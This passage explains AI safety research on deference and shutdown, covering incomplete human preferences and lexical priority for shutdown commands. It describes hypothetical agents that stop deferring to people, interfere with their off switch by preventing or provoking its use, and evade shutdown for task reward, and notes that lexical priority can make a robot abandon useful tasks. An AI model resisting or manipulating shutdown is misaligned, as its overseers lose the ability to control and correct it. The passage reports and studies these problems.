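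People may also face options that they can't rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person choosing between such options will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose a person can't rank the options in one choice out of five, tosses a coin for those, and never errs otherwise. Any complete ranking the robot fits will disagree with half of the coin tosses, so the person appears to err 10% of the time. A robot that is 95% confident that its own choice is right then stops deferring to them, although they have made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that the robot should be able to learn incomplete preferences. For example, people who compare answers from language models would need a way to report that they can't rank a pair.

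The December paper also addresses a harder requirement, that a machine shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, and otherwise do its job well. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that an agent which meets a few harmless-looking conditions will, in many situations, interfere with its off switch. It will try either to keep people from using the switch or to get them to use it, and will accept a loss to do so. Benavoli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to treating the value of shutting down as a fixed amount added to the value of the task. They make the value of shutting down depend on what the human has just asked for, and give the instruction *lexical priority*, which means the robot compares plans first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. An ordinary penalty of 1,000 for evading shutdown would not be enough, because the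 robot would still evade shutdown to complete a task worth 1,001.

Under lexical priority, the robot's deference no longer depends on having something to learn. The robot obeys even if it is certain that the human is wrong, so the preschool car would stop for the toddler. Lexical priority can also make the robot useless when outcomes are uncertain. If the robot ranks plans first by the probability that it will obey, it will abandon any task to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion.
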